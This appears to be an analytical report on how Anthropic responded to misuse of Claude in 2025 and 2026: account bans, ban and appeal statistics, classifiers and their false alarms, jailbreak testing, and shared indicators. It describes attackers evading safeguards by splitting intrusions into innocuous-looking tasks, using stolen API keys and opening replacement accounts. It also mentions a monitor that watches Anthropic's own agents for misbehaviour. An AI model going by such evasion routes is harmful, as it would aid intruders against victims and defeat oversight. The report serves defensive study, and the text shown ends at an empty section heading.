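# What Anthropic did after its 2025 threat intelligence findings: account bans, classifiers and indicator sharing

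## The 2025 reports and the responses they record

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude through a chat website, a programming interface that connects it to other software, and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code from the user's command line. Some people use Claude for fraud, hacking or political manipulation, and in 2025 Anthropic published three reports on this misuse. The reports cover 15 cases, each involving one actor or operation. For ten of these cases, Anthropic reported at least one response, such as banning accounts, building a new detection tool or passing technical evidence to another company or a government.

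### The team and its terms

All three reports come from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates serious real-world misuse of Claude. Jacob Klein leads the team. According to his RSA Conference speaker profile, it also looks for new ways around Anthropic's defences. The team is part of Safeguards, which writes the rules for using Claude, tests models before release and enforces the rules afterwards.

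According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), automated systems screen incoming traffic, while Threat Intelligence investigators study the most severe misuse and the patterns those systems might miss. The investigators compare accounts with typical usage, check outside reports against Anthropic's own data, and watch hacker forums and messaging platforms. The published cases therefore lean towards activity that got past the automated screening, so they are a poor sample for judging how often it works.

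Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the team's routine. Investigators pick up a lead, then work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They ban the accounts and use the findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards. "When relevant", they also share what they learned with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public.

Anthropic reserves bans, which end an account's access to Claude, for severe cases. Its milder measures are to warn a user, add instructions that steer Claude's answer, or stop Claude from answering. Because a ban applies to an account and not to the person behind it, the company also runs defences against fraudulent sign-ups.

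A classifier is an automated screening tool. Most of Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to recognise a particular kind of rule-breaking, and several can run at once during a conversation. They check what the user types and what Claude writes, sometimes before the answer reaches the user. Anthropic also has detection methods that work across many conversations. A tool called Clio groups conversations by topic while protecting users' privacy. Hierarchical summarisation summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal misuse that looks harmless in any single interaction.

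An indicator of compromise is a technical trace that an attacker leaves, such as an IP address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Companies share indicators so that others can search their own systems for them. Anthropic both sends and receives them. In one of the August cases, a North Korean group tried to open Claude accounts from IP addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported.

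### Fifteen cases in three reports

The first report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), has "March 2025" in its title, but Anthropic published it on 23 April. March is when the company detected the cases, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The report is a blog post with four cases:

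- A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X to push the political messages of clients in several countries.
- A skilled developer tried to build a way into internet-connected security cameras with leaked passwords.
- A group of fraudsters posed as hiring managers to deceive job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe.
- A beginner built malware well beyond their own level of skill.

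Of these cases, Anthropic had confirmed real-world success only in the influence operation, whose personas had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts.

Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a 25-page document with ten cases, on 27 August. Some cases carry a GTG number, Anthropic's label for a group that misuses AI.

- A cybercriminal, GTG-2002, stole data from what may have been 17 or more organisations, among them healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded money for keeping it private.
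- North Korean IT workers used false identities to win and hold remote jobs at technology companies, earning money for the regime.
- A seller based in the UK, GTG-5004, developed ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200.
- A Chinese actor spent nine months on operations against Vietnamese critical infrastructure and appears to have broken into telecommunications providers and government databases.
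- The North Korean campaign known as "Contagious Interview", which targets software developers through fake job offers, tried to establish itself on Claude.
- A Russian-speaking developer created malware, samples of which appeared on the public scanning site VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code.
- A member of a Russian-language hacking forum used Claude to profile victims from data stolen off their computers.
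- A Spanish-speaking actor maintained an invitation-only shop for stolen credit cards.
- A Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users offered Claude, among other models, to people running romance scams.
- Another actor launched a service supplying synthetic identities.

The third report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), appeared on 13 November together with a blog post of the same name. It covers a single case, in which GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against roughly 30 companies and government agencies and got into a handful of them.

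These 15 are a selection. Anthropic said in the March post that it had left out other activity and had picked the four cases because they clearly illustrated emerging trends.

### The stated responses, case by case

In the table, "not stated" means that neither the report nor its accompanying blog post covers that point for that case. The August blog post covers only three of the ten August cases, but it includes some responses that are missing from the full report. The table marks these "blog".

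| Case | Ban | Change to detection | Partners told | Authorities told | Victims told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: political personas | Yes | General statement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| March: security cameras | Yes | General statement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| March: recruitment fraud | Yes | General statement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| March: novice malware maker | Yes | General statement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
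| August: data extortion (GTG-2002) | Yes | Tailored classifier; another new detection method | Yes, with indicators | Yes, with indicators (blog) | Not stated |
| August: North Korean IT workers | Yes | Better tools for matching indicators | Yes, in general terms (blog) | Yes (blog) | Not stated |
| August: ransomware seller (GTG-5004) | Yes | New methods for detecting malware | Yes (blog) | Not stated | Not stated |
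| August: Vietnamese infrastructure | Not stated | Extra monitoring; new detection systems | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| August: "Contagious Interview" | Two of four accounts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| August: Russian-speaking malware developer | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| August: victim profiling | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
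| August: stolen-card shop | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| August: romance-scam bot | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| August: synthetic identities | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| November: espionage (GTG-1002) | Yes | Improved classifiers; early-detection systems in prototype | Yes | Yes | Yes, "where appropriate" |

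The "general statement" for March is a single sentence in which Anthropic wrote that each case had "fed into our broader set of controls", without naming a tool or method. The partner entry for the North Korean IT workers is based on a line near the end of the August blog post, where Anthropic said that it had shared findings, including indicators of misuse, with "third-party safety teams". Anthropic placed that line after the post's three cases and did not link it to any one of them.

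If the blog post is included, Anthropic told authorities about four of the 15 cases and partners about four. The full reports alone mention only two for each group.

Anthropic also issued a separate, longer report on the March influence operation, by Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein, who also wrote the August report. The table's entries for that case come from the shorter post. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site that quoted the three researchers, called the operation "now-disrupted" and gave no further detail of the response. Neither its article nor Anthropic's post mentions a warning to Facebook or X, where the personas had accounts.

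### Wider over the year, and uneven

Anthropic reported doing more as the year went on. In March it reported banning accounts and drawing general lessons. By August it was also describing tools made for particular kinds of abuse and mentioning indicators, including those it shared about the extortion case and those it collected to find North Korean workers. In November it also reported notifying "affected entities", in both the short blog post and the full report. It still described applying general lessons, writing that it had incorporated the extortion case (in August) and the attack pattern (in November) into its broader controls.

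Part of this growth probably comes from the cases themselves. Anthropic had not confirmed that the camera, recruitment or novice-malware schemes had worked, so it could hardly have notified their victims. The March report is also a blog post with a few paragraphs per case, while the November one is a 13-page document about a single operation, with a section headed "Our response". The August extortion case and the November espionage case are easier to compare, since in both an intruder used Claude Code to break into organisations that Anthropic could at least count. The difference remains between these two cases. In November, Anthropic reported notifying affected organisations "where appropriate", which could mean every target or only two. For the extortion case, which potentially put hospitals' and emergency services' data at stake, it reported sharing indicators with partners and authorities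 but did not mention notifying the victims. Whether it told them directly, left that to the authorities or did neither is unknown.

The August report also covers responses unevenly. Its three long cases (data extortion, the IT workers and the ransomware seller) each end with a passage headed "Mitigation". Two of the shorter ones have a sentence or so on the response. For the Vietnamese case, Anthropic wrote that it added monitoring and shared intelligence with authorities, but it did not mention a ban, so it is unclear whether it closed the accounts or kept watching them. For "Contagious Interview", it described an automatic ban on two of four new accounts, after which the group abandoned the other two. Existing defences worked in that case, and Anthropic reported no change to them afterwards.

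The remaining five cases, the Russian-speaking malware developer and the four frauds, have no stated response. They make up half of the August cases and a third of the year's total, and include the romance-scam bot, which had many users, and malware that may have been in active use.

It is reasonable to guess that Anthropic banned accounts in all five of these cases, although the entries don't say so. The August report's opening summary promised an account of "the steps we've taken to detect and counter their abuse", and banning accounts is a standard step in the routine described on the team's web page. It would also be odd for investigators to write up a shop for stolen cards and leave its owner's account open. Careless editing is a likelier reason for the omissions, at least in part, since the short entries show other signs of it. The entry on synthetic identities has one sentence of its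 own and then repeats the text about the stolen-card shop, including the profile of the actor. The entry on victim profiling contains a sentence about refining "evasion techniques" that doesn't fit there and also appears in the entry on the malware developer, where it does. There is less evidence that Anthropic changed its detection or shared information in these cases, since it says it shares only when that is relevant.

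Anthropic's next report of this kind, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), was published on 10 September 2026 and names the March, August and November reports as its predecessors. It covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from cyber operations and surveillance to attempts to copy Claude's abilities into rival models. The report opens with one statement about Anthropic's response to all the cases, so none is left without a recorded response. Anthropic states that in each case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards with what it learned, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

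The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) paraphrases "disrupted" as a statement that Anthropic had banned the accounts. That is a fair reading, because the team's web page uses "disrupt" as its heading for bans. The part of the statement about sharing is much weaker, since it would be true whether Anthropic shared intelligence on nearly all of the cases or on only a few. The statement also doesn't cover anything before December 2025, so it fills none of the gaps in the August table entries.

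## Account bans

A banned person can still open another account, use someone else's or switch to another company's model. A ban also doesn't undo earlier harm. The ransomware seller's packages ran without Claude, so any copies buyers already had would have kept working after Anthropic closed the seller's account. According to Anthropic, the August 2025 extortionist gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay, and closing a Claude account didn't cancel that deadline or recover the stolen data.

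Anthropic can also suspend an account instead of banning it. Its Transparency Hub, a web page with enforcement figures, lists warnings, suspension and termination (a ban) as possible actions (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, adds throttling (restricting how fast or how much someone can use Claude) and limiting access. According to the Hub, Anthropic may act if it "learn[s]" that a user has broken the rules, but the policy requires only that it "suspect" the user may have done so.

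Anthropic's preferred word in its threat reports is "disruption", which is broader and vaguer than "ban". In the August extortion case, it covered bans, a new classifier and shared indicators. Anthropic used the heading "Auto-disruption" for automatic bans alone when it described "Contagious Interview", the North Korean fake-job campaign. A reader can tell from the word that Anthropic interfered with an operation, but not how it did so or whether the operation stopped.

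### How bans worked in four cases

Bans came earliest in the "Contagious Interview" case. The group created four accounts on 22 October 2024. Two were automatically banned before the group had entered any prompts, and the other two stayed idle because the group chose to leave. In the summary at the top of the entry, Anthropic wrote that the actor was "immediately detected and banned", which could be read as meaning that all four accounts were banned.

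The bans may have kept the group off Claude, but they didn't stop its campaign. Anthropic cited outside research that counted more than 140 victims worldwide, and noted that the group had since developed new malware. Anthropic said only that the bans had "potentially" prevented the group from using Claude to improve its operation. That caution is sensible, since the first addresses had been reported but the group could have returned later from others that hadn't.

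In the November 2025 espionage case (GTG-1002), Anthropic spent ten days mapping the ongoing operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Banning accounts one by one cuts off each one sooner, but it may alert the operators while they still have accounts that investigators haven't found. Waiting to ban all the accounts at once would have avoided that warning but given the intruders more time inside their victims' networks.

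Those intruders had also collected material that a ban couldn't recover. A later study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), describes how the group used Claude to harvest login keys from a victim's systems and package tens of thousands of internal records for removal. Stolen keys work until the victim replaces them, so a ban protects the victim much better if someone also tells them about the break-in.

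The nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets is harder to interpret because Anthropic mentioned monitoring but no ban. Anthropic found the actor by actively looking for threats, which it called "ad hoc threat hunting", but didn't say how far into the nine months this happened. Leaving such an account open for a while can let investigators watch it and learn who the targets are, but the actor keeps getting help with its attacks. Even if Anthropic did ban the accounts and left this out of the report, the ban may have come after most of the damage.

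Bans don't fit some of the 2026 cases, because the attackers were using their victims' accounts. They did this with stolen API keys, the secret codes that programs send to a service to identify the customer. Anthropic suspected that one group of attackers, tracked as GTG-50014, belonged to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They stole a target's AI keys from the target's software suppliers and used one key for roughly three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. One of the attackers also kept building a shop for stolen payment cards. A politically motivated hacker in the same report also used stolen keys.

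Banning the account in such a case would cut off a paying customer who had done nothing wrong, while the thief could switch to another stolen key. The obvious remedy is to cancel the key and tell the customer, which would stop this route into Claude. But that isn't a ban, and it presumably wouldn't appear in Anthropic's ban totals. The Next Web read "disrupted" as "banned the accounts", which is reasonable for most of the September 2026 report but doesn't fit this case well.

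### The half-yearly totals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and overturns (bans reversed after an appeal). Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The total fell to 690,000 in the August 2025 edition of Anthropic's Hub, then rose to 1.45 million in the January 2026 edition and 11.4 million in the July 2026 edition. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

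| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The last column does not show the share of all bans that were wrong, because there were only three to five appeals for every 100 bans, and the people who appeal probably differ from those who don't. Someone who registered fifty accounts to run a scam has little reason to appeal the loss of one. Someone banned by mistake has more reason to appeal, but may not bother if opening a new account is easier.

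If the 10.6% rate applied to every ban, Anthropic would have wrongly closed about 1.2 million accounts in six months of 2026. If every ban that it didn't overturn was correct, the number would be at most 42,000, or about 0.4% of bans. Neither assumption is reliable, because Anthropic can reject a justified appeal or give a rule-breaker a second chance, and some appeals may concern bans from the previous half-year or still await a decision.

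The overturn rate rose between the last two periods, as bans and appeals each grew about eightfold while overturns grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. It may also have started issuing more bans that users can easily show to be mistaken, for instance by proving that they live in a country where Claude is available.

Anthropic doesn't explain the jump to 11.4 million bans alongside the figures. It may be related to a longer list of reasons for acting against an account. The August 2025 edition mentions only the Usage Policy. By January 2026 Anthropic had added its consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy, which governs where people may use Claude. But the January edition covers a half-year with only 1.45 million bans, so the added rules would explain the jump only if Anthropic enforced them much harder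 afterwards.

There is some evidence of stricter enforcement. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes the company closing accounts and expanding detection after reports that Chinese firms had reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs, which hide a user's location. Stricter enforcement may account for part of the rise, but a few companies seem unlikely to have needed millions of accounts. Automated bulk sign-ups could also explain the rise, since one operator can create thousands of accounts and each would count as a separate ban.

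Child exploitation is the only type of harm with its own count on the Hub, and it can account for few of the bans. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up about 0.1% of the total.

Anthropic doesn't break down the 11.4 million accounts by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many belonged to hackers and how many to people in unsupported countries. The Hub also doesn't make clear whether "Banned Accounts" includes suspensions. Outsiders can't identify the 15 cases from 2025 in these totals either. Anthropic mentioned "a large number of accounts" for the North Korean IT workers and a single account for the ransomware seller. The two "Contagious Interview" bans are presumably among the 1.1 million for late 2024, but they are too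 few to make a visible difference to that total.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026 Guru and colleagues published a more detailed analysis of a much smaller set of bans, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the Threat Intelligence team had identified the accounts. The researchers summarised the activity on each account, extracted the attack techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

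Most of the users were preparing attacks. They used AI to develop malware on 560 of the accounts (67%). They used it on only 54 (6.5%) for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network they had already entered. Users misused Claude Code on about 80% of the accounts.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or possible consequences. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed to this increase, but they also found more users asking for help inside networks they had already broken into.

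The study is good evidence that Anthropic bans people for serious hacking, if its description of the accounts is accurate, but it is a poor guide to bans in general. The researchers chose accounts with enough recorded activity to analyse, so the sample excludes accounts banned before their first prompt and leans towards people who had already used Claude a fair amount. It is also a tiny share of all bans, since Anthropic banned more than 1,700 times as many accounts in the second half of 2025 alone. The researchers use "accounts" and "actors" almost interchangeably, but GTG-1002 had several accounts, so the 832 accounts may belong to fewer than 832 attackers.

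Outsiders can examine the method and the overall results, but the researchers anonymised the data, so nobody else can match an account to a known criminal or judge whether a ban was justified. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that Verizon, the American telecommunications company, published some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, but the accounts and risk scores still came from Anthropic.

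The EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on how it moderates content in certain features of Claude.ai, its chat website. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025. In the written overview, Anthropic says it "takes account-level actions for violative accounts", but does not separate bans from suspensions or link these actions to particular cases. The figures are in a separate spreadsheet that follows an official EU template, which Anthropic says does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

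The report uses an official template, so Anthropic doesn't choose the categories, which is an advantage over the Hub. But it is a weak check on the 2025 cases. It covers eight months and the Hub reports by half-year, so their figures can't be compared directly. It also covers only parts of Claude.ai, so it leaves out misuse through Claude Code, the tool used in both the extortion and espionage cases.

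### Whether banned users stay out

In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that some users could return through replacement accounts, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports. It also estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it limited or ended their access. The filing doesn't identify these customers, and many of them may have broken rules unrelated to crime. Still, at that share of revenue, some must have used Claude heavily before Anthropic acted.

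It is hard to prove that a banned actor stayed away, because one who returns unnoticed looks the same as one who never returned. Anthropic could publish how many banned actors it later recognised on new accounts, how soon they came back and how long the new accounts lasted. A low number would be hard to interpret without knowing how many returns Anthropic had missed. With the company's agreement, outside testers could help estimate this by getting accounts banned on purpose, trying to return with new email addresses, payment cards and internet connections, and counting how often they were caught.

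Outsiders can learn a little about what happened after some of the 2025 cases without Anthropic's help. Anthropic's August report named the forums where the ransomware seller advertised and gave the seller's website and contact address. A security researcher could see whether the seller was still in business and, more usefully, whether new versions of the ransomware had appeared. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't write such software without AI, so new versions would suggest that the seller had found help from Claude, another model or a more skilled partner.

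Banned users may switch to another model. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the study of 832 accounts, points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. A ban could therefore keep someone off Claude permanently but make little difference to that person's victims.

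Identity checks could make bans apply to people as well as accounts, because a company that knows who was behind a banned account can refuse to open another in that person's name. Anthropic has begun to use such checks, at least to enforce its rules on location. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. Identity checks would have done little against the attackers in GTG-50014, whose stolen key belonged to a legitimate customer.

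## Classifiers and other changes to detection

Anthropic's investigators apparently found the August 2025 extortionist (GTG-2002) through "ad hoc threat hunting", which is also how they found the actor behind the Vietnamese intrusions. Such searches depend on someone deciding to look, so after a case like this Anthropic tries to use what the investigators learned to build a tool that detects similar behaviour automatically.

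### From a case to a detection tool

Anthropic has given the most detail about a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran hundreds of artificial test prompts through it and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier over further rounds, then began running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic.

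In a criminal case, the investigators' account of what the actor did would replace NNSA's list. When the finished classifier flags something, Anthropic can intervene in the answer or send the activity for review. With Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, it can also hand the request to a less capable model, which it calls a "fallback". According to SC Media, Fable 5's cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe first checks the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer) for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the probe flagged.

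Indicator matching looks for known traces rather than judging a conversation, so it can work before anyone has typed a prompt, as in the "Contagious Interview" case. Anthropic uses a similar technique for images of child sexual abuse, comparing the digital fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known images. Matching is quick and rarely ambiguous, but it only works if someone has already recorded the trace. A classifier can catch a new user with no history if they do something it was built to recognise.

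Clio is useful when nobody yet knows what to look for, because analysts can notice an unusual group of conversations without starting from individual users' chats. Anthropic discovered the Russian-speaking malware developer in the August report this way, and also used Clio, along with hierarchical summarisation, to investigate the March cases. Investigators still have to work out whether the people behind the conversations are criminals, researchers or students.

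Some misuse is visible only across many requests. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's half-yearly report on the dangers of its models, reports that the company caught several attacks made through stolen accounts or keys only by looking at requests over time. Anthropic therefore wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. This conflicts with the expectations of customers who chose Claude on the understanding that Anthropic would keep nothing.

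### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 10 million conversations with Claude are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

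If Anthropic banned every flagged user in this example, it would ban more than a hundred innocent people for each guilty one, so it needs to review the flags first. If reviewers dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones, about 100 harmless conversations and 86 malicious ones would remain, and nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. But the reviewers would also have dismissed nine or ten malicious conversations that the classifier had caught.

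Anthropic has faced this trade-off in a system that monitors its own AI agents for misbehaviour. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the same document, a second filtering stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Staff then read around 50 of the remaining records a week.

The nuclear classifier did well on a test that differed from ordinary use. It caught 94.8% of the harmful artificial prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare in real traffic. The test was also too small to rule out a low false-alarm rate. If it contained 100 harmless prompts, for instance, flagging none of them would still be compatible with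 a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 300,000 false flags in the invented example.

On real traffic, the classifier raised false alarms, flagging people who were only discussing events in the Middle East. Hierarchical summarisation, which looked at several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was there. That is a small but fairly good test, since the testers couldn't have adjusted their behaviour to the classifier.

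### What Anthropic claimed in 2025

For its cybercrime tools, Anthropic published much less. The table gives its wording on each case where it described a specific change.

| Case and document | Anthropic's wording | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August report | "began developing a tailored classifier specifically for this type of activity" | In development |
| Data extortion, August blog post | "have also developed a tailored classifier" | Built, but not clearly in use |
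| North Korean IT workers, August report | "improved our tooling for collecting, storing, and correlating known indicators of compromise" | Improved |
| Ransomware seller, August report | "implemented new methods for detecting malware upload, modification, and generation" | In use |
| Vietnamese infrastructure, August report | "new detection systems now online" | In use |
| Espionage, November report | "improving our cyber-focused classifiers" | Improved |
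| Espionage, November report | "prototyping proactive early detection systems for autonomous cyber attacks" | Prototype |

The first two rows conflict, although Anthropic published both documents on 27 August. They also differ on the second tool built after the extortion case. The full report can be read to mean that Anthropic had only begun work on this tool too, while in the blog post Anthropic said it had "introduced" it.

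Anthropic may have written the full report, which says it "began developing" the classifier, before the blog post, which says "developed", and not updated it. In November, Anthropic dated the extortion findings to June 2025, yet the August report places the attacks on 17 organisations "in just the last month". If that passage dates from June or July, the company could have finished the classifier by the time it wrote the blog post. Alternatively, whoever condensed the 25-page report into a short post may have changed the wording without meaning to claim more. "Began developing" is safer to rely on, and even "developed" doesn't establish that Anthropic was using the classifier to screen conversations.

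The full report and the blog post also differ, though less, on the North Korean workers. The full report describes better tools for handling indicators in general, from both public sources and private sharing, while the blog post mentions only "the known indicators of this scam". The general tools would be more useful because Anthropic could also use them against other groups.

None of these documents gives a launch date, a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for any of the tools. Anthropic has some reason to withhold precise figures, which could help criminals work out what goes unnoticed. But a launch date or the share of flags that reviewers confirmed would reveal little about how a classifier works, and either would be more informative to outsiders than the word "tailored".

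Anthropic detected the espionage group GTG-1002 in mid-September, about three weeks after announcing the extortion classifier. Although GTG-1002 also used Claude Code to break into organisations, this does not prove that the classifier had failed. The classifier may not have been running yet, and it was meant for "this type of activity", whereas GTG-1002 was spying and made no ransom demands. The group's work also reached Claude as small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, which would be hard to detect for any tool that judged them one at a time.

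It is also unclear whether the classifier detected the campaign. Anthropic wrote that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", which could refer to a classifier, a monitor of account activity or something else. The company gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell whether the group went unnoticed for days or months. To show whether the classifier worked, Anthropic would have to say when it went live, whether it screened the group's accounts and when it first flagged one of them.

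The September 2026 report gives at least one clearer example of a finding that led to new detections. After a tip from the research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic removed an account that produced pro-Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. It then used the operation's "behavioral signatures" to build automated detections that identify and block similar operations. The entry doesn't mention whether those detections have caught anyone since.

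### Evidence from other classifiers

The evidence is better for classifiers that Anthropic built for other purposes. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. Its accompanying report covered automated tests, attempts by human testers to defeat the safeguards, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents later research on the same approach and states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Anthropic can therefore probably build a working classifier when it puts in enough effort, but whether it put similar effort into the data extortion classifier is unknown.

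Fable 5's cyber classifiers are closer to the 2025 cases. Anthropic designed them to block ransomware, malware development, data exfiltration, and hacking techniques used by both criminals and professional security testers. That covers much of what the extortionist and the ransomware seller did. The classifiers don't cover fraud or scams, so tests of them don't apply to the romance-scam bot or the recruitment fraudsters. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics.

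The outside results are encouraging but limited. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an external partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, using 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards). The model complied with none of the requests. These were single requests, whereas the extortion and espionage operations continued over many sessions. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, one that would work across many kinds of harmful request. Narrower jailbreaks may still exist, and Anthropic concluded in the system card, its published record of the model's tests, that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult" but possible.

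Based on the August 2026 Risk Report, thezvi concluded that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If a weaker tester finds no jailbreaks, that shouldn't count for much. Anthropic now also takes reports from any security researcher through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or on the Mythos models, its restricted-access counterparts. The safeguards may have deterred criminals, but Fable 5 had been out only for the last few months of the period, and Anthropic can't count misuse it missed. The criminals in the report's cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic had set a wider "safety margin" on Fable 5 than on earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Good results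 on Fable 5 may therefore overstate the protection on the models criminals were using.

Because of the wide margin, the safeguards also divert some legitimate work to an older model. Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. That figure includes justified fallbacks, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had diverted his routine incident response and forensics work to the older Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, which suggests that most of the earlier ones were unnecessary. The later Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, according to Anthropic, but its safeguards still triggered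 more readily than those on Opus 5.

Outsiders can measure false alarms more easily than missed attacks, because anyone can send harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous study by seconds0, used academic multiple-choice questions. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so such results can quickly go out of date. Outsiders also need to see when a safeguard has acted. Anthropic at first concealed this for some of Fable 5's safeguards, then apologised after researchers objected, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

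### Eleven months without biological classifiers

A classifier's test results apply only when it is running, and from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations, so nothing reached a reviewer.

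Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but it depends on another classifier whose miss rate on this material is unknown.

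The public knows about the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026. Someone testing the public version of Claude during those eleven months would have found the classifiers working normally. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in its February 2026 Risk Report, and it has since raised that report's estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In April 2026, it learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained an API key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers for roughly two weeks.

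## Sharing indicators and notifying authorities and victims

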